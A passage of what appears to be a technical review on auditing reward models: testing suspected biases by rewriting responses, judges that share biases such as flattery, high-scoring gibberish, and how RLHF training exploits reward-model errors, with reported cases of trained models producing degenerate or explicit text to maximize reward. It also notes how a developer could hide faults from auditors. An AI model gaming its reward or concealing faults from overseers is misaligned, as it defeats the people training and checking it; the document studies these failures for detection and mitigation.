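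To find biases, He and colleagues kept only explanations that passed both editing tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. From 50 pairs scored by one Mistral-based model, they found six biases, including preferences for padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's own details and precise-looking confidence figures. Retraining the model on examples that penalize these features raised its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases accounted for less than a third of the gain.

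ARGO and RewardExplainer can detect a modest preference that decides many everyday comparisons, such as one for accepting a false premise, even if it never dominates the highest-scoring texts. ARGO also shows how a reward model trades one quality against another. But neither can reveal much about behavior that is missing from its pairs. If a feature decides one pair in 1,000, a rubric that omits it loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which is far too little to affect training. Both methods would therefore miss triple spaces, bold one-word answers and high-scoring gibberish. A search for extremes can find them because it covers text that ordinary data lack.

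The methods also work well in sequence. Every rubric line, explanation and pattern in a list of extremes is a candidate attribute, and researchers can test each one by measuring R(A) and J(A) on held-out prompts.

### When a rewrite changes more than the attribute

The accuracy of R(A) depends on the edits. Wang and colleagues usually compare an original response with one rewrite, so any unintended change in the rewrite also affects the result. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem in *RATE* with an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked.

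One such review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after the rewrite, which would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. The method, RATE, always compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that the unwanted changes cancel out on average.

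The cancellation assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, and that those changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. The first assumption can fail because removing an attribute is often harder than adding it. He et al. had a language model grade rewrites out of 10 for minimal, accurate editing. With direct instructions, additions scored 9.4 but removals only 8.0. Marking the phrases that express the attribute before editing them raised the score for removals to 9.3.

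Two responses can receive high grades as a comparison and still differ in more than the intended attribute. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the attribute is answering directly before giving context, and the question is why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response contradicts itself about whether they can. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raises the score from 0.30 to 3.03, but some of that gain may come from clearing up the contradiction.

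Wang and colleagues' pairs have a similar problem. Nine of the ten confirmed attributes add words, and many of the printed originals are bare refusals such as "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence to such a short refusal changes its length and tone as well as its content, and the reward model might give a higher score with almost any second sentence. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the same refusals would test this, and R(A) should be measured relative to that control.

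Using three rewriters protects against the quirks of any one of them, but not against unintended changes that all three make, such as correcting typos. If an attribute is mechanical, like triple spaces or a stock closing phrase, a short program can make the edit without any unintended changes.

### When the judge has the same bias

J(A) determines which attributes count as biases, so the search will discard any fault the judge favors. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, three leading language models preferred the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. With such a judge, J(A) for flattery would be around 0.8, and the search would treat it as an improvement and discard it, however much the reward model over-rewarded flattery.

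*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar cycle of proposing and testing on seven language models used as judges, and counted 14 to 48 biases in each. The counts are probably too high, because *BiasScope* treated any increase in a judge's error rate as confirming a bias. The judges were also small (at most 14 billion parameters), and larger models from the same family had fewer biases. Surface noise is another risk for attributes that involve formatting. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) concerns irregular spelling and punctuation that lead judges to report bias where there is none.

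The judge can also treat an attribute as a bias when some people would value it. It disliked the suggestion to see a mental health professional, which some people would find considerate, so whether that suggestion is a bias depends on whose opinion counts. Invented details about an event that never happened, however, are false regardless of the judge's preferences. Where facts, working code or a correct calculation can settle the matter, they are a better standard than a second language model, which may share the first one's preferences.

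A small human check is practical for the remaining attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. With 100 pairs, the standard error of J(A) is about 0.05, so 0.2 is easy to distinguish from 0.5, but 0.4 barely is. Checking all ten confirmed biases this way would take 3,000 votes, and the closest cases would need more.

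## Checking whether an extreme is typical of the reward model

Adding a feature to ordinary responses tests one suspected bias at a time. An auditor with a list of extreme outputs also needs to know whether the list as a whole helps predict how the reward model ranks ordinary text. Researchers studying image networks faced the same problem earlier, and their results are mostly discouraging.

### Results from image networks

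Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose feature visualizations had nothing to do with how the networks processed photographs. They started with Inception-V1, a well-known image classifier, and attached a small circuit to each unit in its last layer. The circuit includes a detector that is 99.5% accurate at telling photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualization. The altered unit responds to photographs as the original did, but when the input is synthetic, it responds to a different pattern that the researchers chose. A unit for feathers can therefore have a visualization that looks like a donut or the Mona Lisa. Changing every visualization in the layer lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

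The trick also works without a detector. Optimized images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so in a different network, Geirhos and colleagues added filters that contribute nothing until the activation is higher than photographs ever make it. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

A developer could use such tricks to hide a fault from an auditor, but the more common worry is that unaltered networks have a similar problem. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in the original Inception-V1 by comparing the activations for optimized images and photographs at each layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. An optimized cat image should therefore score close to 1 against cat photographs if the network processes it like one. The average score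 was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third, where some similarity is expected because the optimization targets the last layer.

An auditor could make the same comparison inside a reward model, using the internal state at the last token, where the model computes the score. The similarity between two ordinary high-scoring responses to a prompt would be set to 1, and the similarity between an ordinary high-scoring response and a low-scoring one would be set to 0. If an extreme output's similarity to ordinary high-scoring responses were near 0 in most layers, the model would probably be computing its high score differently than it does for those responses. No published study appears to have made this comparison for extreme outputs.

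Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from extremes. Suppose a person knows which inputs give a function f its highest and lowest values, knows both values, and wants to predict f for a new input. Guessing the midpoint every time keeps the error to at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

The theorem is that no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint of the extremes. For any function and any rule, there is another function with exactly the same extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range between them. If scores run from −10 to 10, for example, the midpoint guess is 0 and can be wrong by 10 points. The result covers neural networks in general, including those that fit their training data as well as possible. For these networks, the extremes do not even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's value is closer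 to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee requires strong extra knowledge about the function, such as that it is a straight line in one variable.

This is a worst-case result. Extremes of real trained networks may often be informative, but showing this requires evidence other than the extremes themselves. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

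*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports how informative the images are to people. Ten participants saw reference images that most and least strongly activated a feature map (a group of units that detect one pattern in different places), then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with optimized reference images, 92% with reference photographs, and little more often than chance with no references. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 65% with a single optimized image and 73% with a single photograph.

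The optimized images helped, but strongly activating photographs helped more. For a reward model, the equivalent of those photographs is the highest- and lowest-scoring of many ordinary samples, and a reader may learn more from these than from strings found by gradient search. However, both photographs in each question came from the ends of the activation range, so the results are weak evidence about middling cases, and most comparisons a reward model makes in use are between middling responses.

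An extreme can also correctly show what a model responds to and still be atypical. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) searched for images that maximize the output of a network that predicts human brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, all five printed images had face-like features, although they had replaced one with the clearest face the method had produced. The network had learned the right category, but its predicted activity was 0.34 for the best image, about four times the 0.08 for a real portrait photograph. Bladon and Bent could recognize the faces as correct because neuroscientists already knew what the region responds to, but an auditor of a reward model usually has no such knowledge to check against.

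### A reward model with one rare string

The argument carries over to text with a simple construction. Take a reward model r and a string s that hardly ever occurs, such as a particular sequence of 20 random letters. Define a new model r′ by

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + 100 if y contains s,

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) otherwise.

If neither response in a pair contains s, r and r′ give each response the same score, so they rank the pair the same way. Suppose s occurs in one response in a million. A test set of 5,000 pairs has 10,000 responses, so the chance that any of them contains s is about 1%. If none does, r and r′ have the same accuracy on the test set.

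However, the maximum is completely different. If the original scores on a prompt span less than 100 points, every response that contains s outscores every response that does not. Subtracting 100 points for a second rare string would change the minimum in the same way.

Two reward models can also share the same highest-scoring response but rank all the others in opposite order. This happens if one model uses the scores r, the other uses −r, and both add the same enormous bonus to one particular response. The highest-scoring response alone therefore does not determine how a model ranks ordinary responses.

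A real search might never find s. As with the hidden passwords, token swaps get no signal from a partly correct string, and a language model would almost never write the whole string by chance. The search would then return the sensible-looking texts that score highest under r. So a reasonable-looking extreme doesn't prove that the model has no strange maximum elsewhere.

A good reply to this argument is that developers train language models to raise a reward model's score, but not to raise a hidden unit's activation. A 100-point bonus for random letters is therefore a serious defect, however accurate the reward model is on ordinary pairs. In the closed-form solution at β = 1, the bonus multiplies a response's relative probability by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. Even if the reference policy produced s only once in 10^30 responses, the ideal trained model would produce it almost every time.

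The reply establishes that the maximum can matter even though it is untypical. A developer who uses r′ to pick the best of 16 responses, or to filter a dataset, will almost never encounter s and will otherwise get the same results as with r. In practice, reinforcement learning also learns only from the responses it samples, so a bonus on a sufficiently rare string may have no effect. An auditor who finds a strange high-scoring text can immediately report a weakness in the reward model, but needs further evidence to claim that the model rewards the same features in ordinary responses.

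### Six checks, starting with ordinary scores

The table lists the checks roughly in the order an auditor would run them.

| Check | Result that suggests a learned preference | Result that suggests an artifact | Run on reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with ordinary responses to the same prompt | Within or slightly beyond their range | Far beyond their range | Partly |
| Add the suspected feature to ordinary responses | Scores move in the same direction | Scores stay put or move the other way | Yes |
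| Make the text more fluent | The score stays extreme | The score returns to normal | Not systematically |
| Repeat with other prompts, starting texts and retrained models | The same feature recurs | The feature appears only once | Yes, but rarely all three |
| Compare with random text | Random text scores much less extremely | Random text is often just as extreme | Yes |
| Ask readers to predict held-out preferences | Readers learn as much from extremes as from ordinary examples | Readers learn nothing from extremes | No |

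No single favorable result is enough to show that an extreme is typical of the reward model. The comparison with random text can rule out luck, but it is especially weak evidence of a learned preference because gibberish can also pass it.

For the comparison with ordinary scores, the auditor draws perhaps 1,000 responses to the same prompt from the reference policy and calculates

z = (score of the extreme − mean ordinary score) / standard deviation of ordinary scores.

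If ordinary responses average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a string that scores 9.5 has a z-score of 5. If scores were normally distributed, only about one ordinary response in 3.5 million would score that high. Something in the string has probably taken the model outside the range that its training comparisons constrained. The silent filters of Geirhos and colleagues relied on this kind of gap, between the strongest activation from ordinary inputs and the activation from optimized ones.

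An extreme score is stronger evidence of a problem than a moderate score is of its absence, because a reward model can overrate bad text without scoring it far above ordinary answers. A second reward model can help find such text. Bukharin and colleagues searched for bad responses that the target model scored well and the second model scored very low.

Zhang and colleagues ran a partial version of this check when they compared each piece of gibberish with one GPT-5 answer, but a single reference answer can be misleading. In their two printed examples for the Qwen-based reward model, the gibberish scored only 2.3 and 1.2 points higher than GPT-5's answer, which may be less than the usual difference between two good answers. They also report that 1% of random strings (eight of 800) scored higher than GPT-5's answer on that model. Each prompt had eight random strings, whose scores typically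 differed by only about 2 points, so all eight high-scoring strings could come from a single prompt on which GPT-5's answer scored unusually low. With several hundred ordinary answers per prompt, the auditor could tell whether the string's score was unusually high or the reference answer's was unusually low.

### Adding the feature to ordinary responses

The most direct check uses the counterfactual pairs described earlier. If the extremes suggest that a model rewards greetings, the auditor adds greetings to ordinary answers and measures the average change in score, R(A). The auditor can then compare this change with the score gap between an extreme string and ordinary answers. Suppose the string scores 8 points higher, and adding its greeting to ordinary answers raises their scores by 1 point. The greeting may be a real bias, but it probably explains only about an eighth of the gap. Removing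 the greeting from the string gives a second estimate, and if the two estimates differ greatly, the greeting's effect depends on the surrounding text.

Fein and colleagues ran tests like this on five reward models and divided the biases they found into simple and complex ones. They call a bias simple if removing one direction from the model's internal state largely corrects it. To find the direction for hedging, for example, they took the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure". They averaged the internal state at the last token over each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. If p is that direction and h is the internal state for some response, the corrected state is

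h_null = h − (p · h) p.

In a reward model whose score is a linear function of h with weights w, the correction lowers the score by exactly (p · h)(w · p). This is the number of points that any response, including an extreme one, gains through the direction p. If w · p is 0.5, an ordinary answer with p · h = 2 gains 1 point, while an extreme with p · h = 12 gains 6. If the extreme's score falls to an ordinary level without those 6 points, the extreme shows a stronger form of a bias that also affects ordinary answers. If it keeps most of its lead, its high score has some other cause. Fein and colleagues did not apply their correction to searched extremes, but doing so would take little extra work because the directions come from ordinary pairs.

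The correction mostly worked on biases involving length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. For an older reward model based on DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length on *RewardBench 2* fell from 0.61 to 0.07, even though the direction came only from school mathematics problems. Fein and colleagues then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems it had not seen. The average strength of the correlation between score and length within a problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

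The correction had a different effect on agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues picked questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, the wrong answer then scored above the right one between 24% and 63% of the time. The correction could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. Preferences for the writing style of particular language models were also in the complex group.

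This division suggests which features of an extreme are most likely to affect the scores of ordinary text too. If a bias acts through one direction, adding more of the feature raises the score of any response, so a search for high scores will exaggerate it. A complex bias has no single quantity to exaggerate. For example, whether agreement deserves a high score depends on whether the user is right, and a high-scoring string full of agreement doesn't show whether it does. An auditor should test complex biases in realistic conversations, even if they are prominent among the extremes.

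Even simple biases vary between models. The DeBERTa-based model favored padded answers, but several newer models penalized padding in correct mathematics answers, probably because their developers had tried to remove a preference for padding. A direction that looks like a fault can also carry useful information. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how strongly the reward model's preferred confidence level correlated with whether the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions raised that correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

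One of the five models Fein and colleagues tested is the Llama-based reward model on which gibberish outscored GPT-5, so we can compare its extremes with its behavior on ordinary text. In the test of agreement, this model scored the user's wrong answer higher 31% of the time, a fault that can't be seen in the gibberish. Fein and colleagues also name the model as an example of overcorrection against long answers. Someone who had read only the gibberish might have guessed that the model rewards length, because the gibberish needed its full 2,048 tokens to reach a very high score.

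### Fluency, repetition and random text

A fluency check measures how much of the score remains when the text is made readable. The thorough method is to plot a fluency curve like the one Thompson and colleagues used. A quicker method is to have a language model rewrite the extreme as grammatical text with the same content, then rescore it. The high-scoring string about "authentic Love", with its bold text and greetings to a friend, could become two plain sentences that praise love and greet the reader. If these still outscored ordinary answers, the content or the friendly tone would be the likely reason; otherwise, the high score would depend on the broken form. The rewriter may improve the text in other ways, so ordinary answers should go through the same rewriting as a control.

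Christian and colleagues observe that many of their high-scoring strings are ungrammatical, and that this is probably a difference between the reward model and the language model that developers eventually train with it. Without a fluency curve, it is hard to tell which parts of those strings would still raise the score in grammatical text.

Repetition can involve prompts, starting texts or reward models, and a failure means something different in each case:

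- A feature that disappears on other prompts may be a real preference with a narrow scope.
- A feature that disappears when the search starts from other text may depend on one local optimum.
- A feature that disappears when the reward model is retrained on the same data with a new random seed probably came from chance in training. It is still a property of the model under audit, but not something the raters taught it.

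When restarts agree, the search keeps finding the same kind of maximum, but that maximum may not resemble ordinary input. Bladon and Bent ran five restarts for each of seven brain regions, and the images agreed most closely for a region that responds to scenes and buildings. All five images for that region consisted of parallel lines that nobody would recognize as places.

Retraining the reward model is the most informative way to repeat the test, but it also takes the most compute. Christian and colleagues retrained reward models for their study of base models, and Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for their own study. Most published extremes come from one or two finished models. Zhang and colleagues studied two reward models with different base models, but the same developer trained both with a shared procedure, so the results are not fully independent.

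Comparing the extreme with random text tests whether a model simply gives erratic scores to anything unfamiliar. The random text should match the extreme in length and, if possible, in how repetitive it is. In a search over single tokens, the rest of the vocabulary serves as the comparison.

Random text cannot replace ordinary text as a baseline. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, the predicted activity of the face region was −0.02 for random noise, 0.08 for the portrait and 0.34 for the optimized image. The optimized image looks like a clear success when compared only with noise, but that comparison misses how far it also is above the real portrait. Similarly, an auditor who compares gibberish only with random tokens can conclude that the gibberish has structure, but not that this structure affects how the reward model scores normal answers.

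### A test with readers

In a version of Borowski and colleagues' experiment adapted for reward models, one group of readers would see the highest- and lowest-scoring texts from a search, another would see ordinary responses with their scores, and a control group would see no examples. All three groups would then predict which of two new, ordinary responses the reward model scores higher. If the extremes are typical, the group that sees them should do clearly better than the control group.

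The control group matters more here than it did for images. People cannot easily guess what activates an unnamed feature map, but they can guess that a reward model gives the better answer a higher score, and they will often be right. The test should therefore include plenty of pairs that the reward model and human raters rank differently, mixed with pairs they rank the same way so that readers cannot succeed by always picking the worse answer.

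The test also needs a lot of predictions. If one group is right 80% of the time and another 85%, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors with 300 predictions from each group, and about 3.6 with 1,500. Both figures assume that the predictions are independent, but predictions from the same reader or about the same prompt are not, so the test needs more predictions than these figures suggest.

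No one appears to have run this test on reward models. He et al. came fairly close by having a judge read a written explanation and pick which of two responses the reward model had scored higher. The judge was right 82% to 92% of the time, but the explainer wrote a new explanation for each pair after seeing which response had scored higher, so an explanation could give away the answer. Accuracy was much lower, at 61% to 80%, when the explainer had learned only to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, without feedback from the reward model.

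He and colleagues also summarized many of these explanations as general tendencies. For one Mistral-based model, these included favoring answers with ordered steps and answers with friendly, validating language. General tendencies are better for a prediction test than individual explanations, because the reader has to apply them to pairs that nobody has explained.

Sodhi and colleagues' rubrics, which come from ordinary pairs, are the nearest existing example. A natural next experiment would have a language model write a second rubric from the same number of examples, using only extreme outputs, and then give the judge each rubric in turn. A third run without a rubric would be the baseline. This would directly measure how much extremes reveal about ordinary preferences, and it would cost much less than a study with human readers. A few human readers could then test whether people learn from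 the same examples as the judge does.

### Verdicts on three findings

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" as favorite one-word answers is highly repeatable, recurring across prompts, model sizes and reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical data. Both words are also answers that chat models give, so fluency is not a problem. But no one has yet made the comparison of full-length answers suggested earlier or run a reader test.

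In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues argue that their earlier gradient searches reproduced the patterns found in single tokens, which they call preliminary evidence that the patterns extend to longer sequences. Those searches used one Gemma-based reward model, however, so they cannot confirm a difference between Gemma and Llama. The 2025 paper is more cautious and describes how far its findings apply in realistic use as uncertain. The difference in preference between Gemma and Llama is therefore real and reproducible in one-word answers, and is unlikely to be an artifact of strange text, but its effect on longer answers remains unknown.

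Triple spaces pass the insertion check, but only on some topics. All three rewriters produced the effect on held-out political prompts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Only one reward model was tested, so it is unclear whether the effect would appear again if the model were retrained. Language models rarely write triple spaces, so the effect can explain almost none of how the reward model ranks ordinary responses.

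The high-scoring gibberish is an artifact, and its reproducible scores do not make it typical of the reward model. It passes the comparison with random text and recurs across prompts and on two reward models. On the Llama-based model, its average score is 26 points above GPT-5's in the stronger of the two set-ups.

Nobody has run the insertion check on the gibberish, and doing so would help find the cause. One printed text, which scored 36.50, repeats a reserved marker, an entry in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text does not contain. The model probably saw that marker rarely or never in training, so deleting every copy and rescoring the text would show how much the marker affects the score. Reserved markers probably don't fully explain the high scores, because another printed text consists mostly of repeated names from computer code and scored 43.75. Adding the end of either text to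 a good answer would show whether the effect needs a whole page of gibberish. If a short addition raises a normal answer's score, the weakness is easier to exploit than it appears from the published texts.

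## Predicting what training will do with the extremes

An artifact does practical harm only if a language model in training finds it and keeps using it. Two early training runs at OpenAI reached the extremes of a reward model's scores, one because of a bug and the other as an experiment.

### Two early cases

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Then a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model still stayed close to natural language. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.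 The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

With the reward reversed, the ideal result of training is π_ref(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), so the bug trained the model to write fluent text with a low score. The model wrote exactly what the instructions had told raters to reject. Among fluent responses, then, the ones this reward model scored lowest reflected its learned objective.

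In one experiment from the same paper, the reward came from a classifier of product reviews. The model wrote fluent, cheerful continuations when trained with the penalty, but without it, the model answered every prompt printed in the paper with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% positive.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) deliberately trained models toward the texts a reward model scores highest. They trained several models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same reward model but varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. Heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One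 model had moved 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". All eight of this model's summaries printed in the paper contain "???", "negatively effecting" and "pls".

Stiennon and colleagues observe that these summaries still give the rough gist of each post. The reward model had therefore learned something about summarizing, and training added artifacts on top of that. A test on ordinary text might have predicted the excessive length, though it would not have suggested "pls halp". When people edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, a later and larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

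### When an extreme is worth its cost

The closed-form solution gives a simple rule for whether training should favor a strange response B over an ordinary response A. Dividing the formula for B by the formula for A and taking logarithms gives

log[π(B | x) / π(A | x)] = [r(x, B) − r(x, A)] / β − cost,

where the cost is log π_ref(A | x) − log π_ref(B | x), the number of nats by which B is less likely than A under the reference policy. B ends up more common than A only if its extra score is greater than β times its cost.

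The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, a 26-point gain offsets a 260-nat drop in log-probability under the original model. The gibberish was up to 2,048 tokens long. At that length, if each token is 5 nats less likely than in an ordinary answer, the whole text is 10,240 nats less likely, and the ideal trained model will practically never write it. If a short, fluent trick is only 10 nats less likely than an ordinary answer, the ideal model writes both equally often when the trick scores 1 point more. When the trick scores 2 points more, the model writes it about 22,000 times as often as the ordinary answer.

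A text's length affects its penalty as much as its strangeness does. Stiennon and colleagues' experiment called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so a distance of 250 nats is also roughly 5 nats per token. But the total is only about a fortieth of the gibberish's, and at β = 0.01 a reward gain of 2.5 points would offset the penalty.

The calculation for the gibberish depends on several assumptions:

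- **The scale of the scores.** The value of β means little without the spread of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a standard deviation of 1. If a reward model's ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the developer divides by it, 26 points become 5.2 and offset only 52 nats.
- **The cost per token.** The 5 nats are a guess, because nobody seems to have published the gibberish's probability under a chat model. The text is repetitive, and language models expect a pattern to continue, so the true figure could be lower. It would have to fall below 0.13 nats per token for the gibberish to be worth writing at β = 0.1.
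- **The number of variants.** Many similar strings may score equally well, and their probabilities add up. If any of ten equally likely tokens would do at each position, the cost falls by about 4,700 nats, which still leaves about 5,500.

Actual training only approximates this optimum because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the language model learns from the responses it samples. A trick that is 10 nats less likely than an ordinary answer is about 22,000 times rarer, so it might turn up about 90 times in the 2 million responses that Ziegler and colleagues sampled in a run. A trick that is 20 nats less likely would probably not turn up at all before training had changed the model.

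Training can still reach an unlikely text in stages if every stage raises the score. If one "pls" raises the score a little, the model will write it more often, and a second "pls" becomes more likely. The garbled summaries must have developed this way, since a text that is 250 nats less likely than usual would never appear in a single sample. An auditor can check for this by scoring partial versions of an extreme text. A score that climbs with each addition is more worrying than one that jumps only when the text is complete, as Zhang and colleagues found when they truncated their gibberish.

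### Errors too large for the penalty

A penalty cannot protect quality if the reward model's errors grow fast enough as responses become rarer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed scores. A score X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(at) · P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0.

A bell curve is light-tailed, and a power law such as P(X > t) = 1/t³ is heavy-tailed.

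The theorem applies when the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target M, however high, and any ε > 0, however small, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of responses that score above a threshold t to c/t and scaling down the probabilities of all the others. The average score rises by about c or more, and the KL divergence is approximately (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, this divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average score by at least 10 points for three kinds of tail.

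| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL, power law 1/t³ | KL, exponential e^(−t) | KL, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats | 50,000 nats |

In the last row of the power-law column, the model answers normally 99.9% of the time and occasionally writes something with an enormous score. Its average score is very high and its KL divergence is almost zero, but its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, quality can stay at the reference policy's level while the score goes to infinity. The closed-form solution can't be used here because Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, is infinite for every β.

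The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Real responses have a maximum length, so their scores are bounded, and the distribution of those scores can look heavy-tailed only over a limited range.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, and so did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues take the results as evidence of light tails, though 16,000 samples provide little evidence about responses that occur once in a billion.

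A faster version of GCG was run on the larger model to search for more extreme texts. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of −1,340 nats under the chat model, or about −10 nats per token. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02 or 0.03 points. (The paper gives 0.026, which fits an average score of −0.33, but its printed formula gives 0.019.) Selecting high-scoring ordinary samples would raise the average far more at the same distance.

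An auditor can do the same for any extreme by dividing its extra score by the KL divergence, in nats, needed to produce it. The text from this search gains about 0.002 points per nat, the gibberish about 0.0025 (assuming 5 nats per token), and the fluent trick 0.2. Training should favor an extreme when this ratio exceeds β. If a longer search keeps finding higher ratios, the reward model may be effectively heavy-tailed.

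Light-tailed error is not enough to make training safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps rising as β falls if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and dependence would explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one point of average quality and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet almost all the highest-scoring responses are mediocre.

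### Training with little or no penalty

Many developers now train language models without a KL penalty, but the published examples mostly use rewards from programs that check answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two successful cases from 2025, one with rule-based rewards and the other with long chains of reasoning. The second is DAPO, a training method that removes the penalty from an earlier algorithm, according to *BFS-PO* (2026). *DARO* (2025) also drops the penalty, calling it "useless or even harmful" when answers can be verified. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varied between domains and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

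The penalty is still standard when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a typical part of RLHF, and *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) also uses it. No one seems to have counted how many developers use it, so an auditor has to ask about the particular training run. This matters most for runs that mix mathematics with open-ended chat, because a weak penalty chosen for the mathematics might also apply to responses that a reward model scores.

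A nominal β can also overstate how strong the penalty is. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty, partly to prevent overfitting to spurious rewards, but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model in training, which resets the penalty to zero. If each round reached its optimum with the same reward model, k rounds at β would end at the same policy as one round at β/k. After 40 such rounds at β = 0.1, even the gibberish's reward would offset the penalty for its assumed 10,240 nats.

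Resets may be safer in practice than this arithmetic suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets worked better than weakening the penalty. It attributes this to each new reference policy keeping the model near a region where the reward model has been reliable.

A stronger penalty is only a partial remedy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that raising β kept the model closer to its starting point but restricted exploration. The penalty limits how far the model moves, whether the change is good or bad, so the model can still learn a trick that earns a high score with little movement.

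### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can also update the reward model as the language model changes. They collect new comparisons of the latest model's responses, train a new reward model, and run reinforcement learning again. Responses that were off-distribution in one round become training data in the next, so raters can reject the artifacts.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds on a 410-million-parameter language model. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and most of the proxies had 70 million. After one round, the gold reward collapsed once the language model moved more than about 200 nats, and it fell below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances, and the proxy's scores were closer to the gold scores. Most of the improvement came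 in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Two choices had a large effect on the results. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was also the safest option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version, a model that had overoptimized in an early round often failed to recover, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Correcting the reward model therefore doesn't necessarily undo what the language model learned from the earlier one.

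These experiments used β = 0.0001, so the penalty for a distance of 250 nats was only 0.025 points of reward. This suggests that the limited number of training steps did more than the penalty to keep the models from moving further. The models were very small, and a gold reward model is more consistent than human raters, so the number of rounds needed in practice could be quite different.

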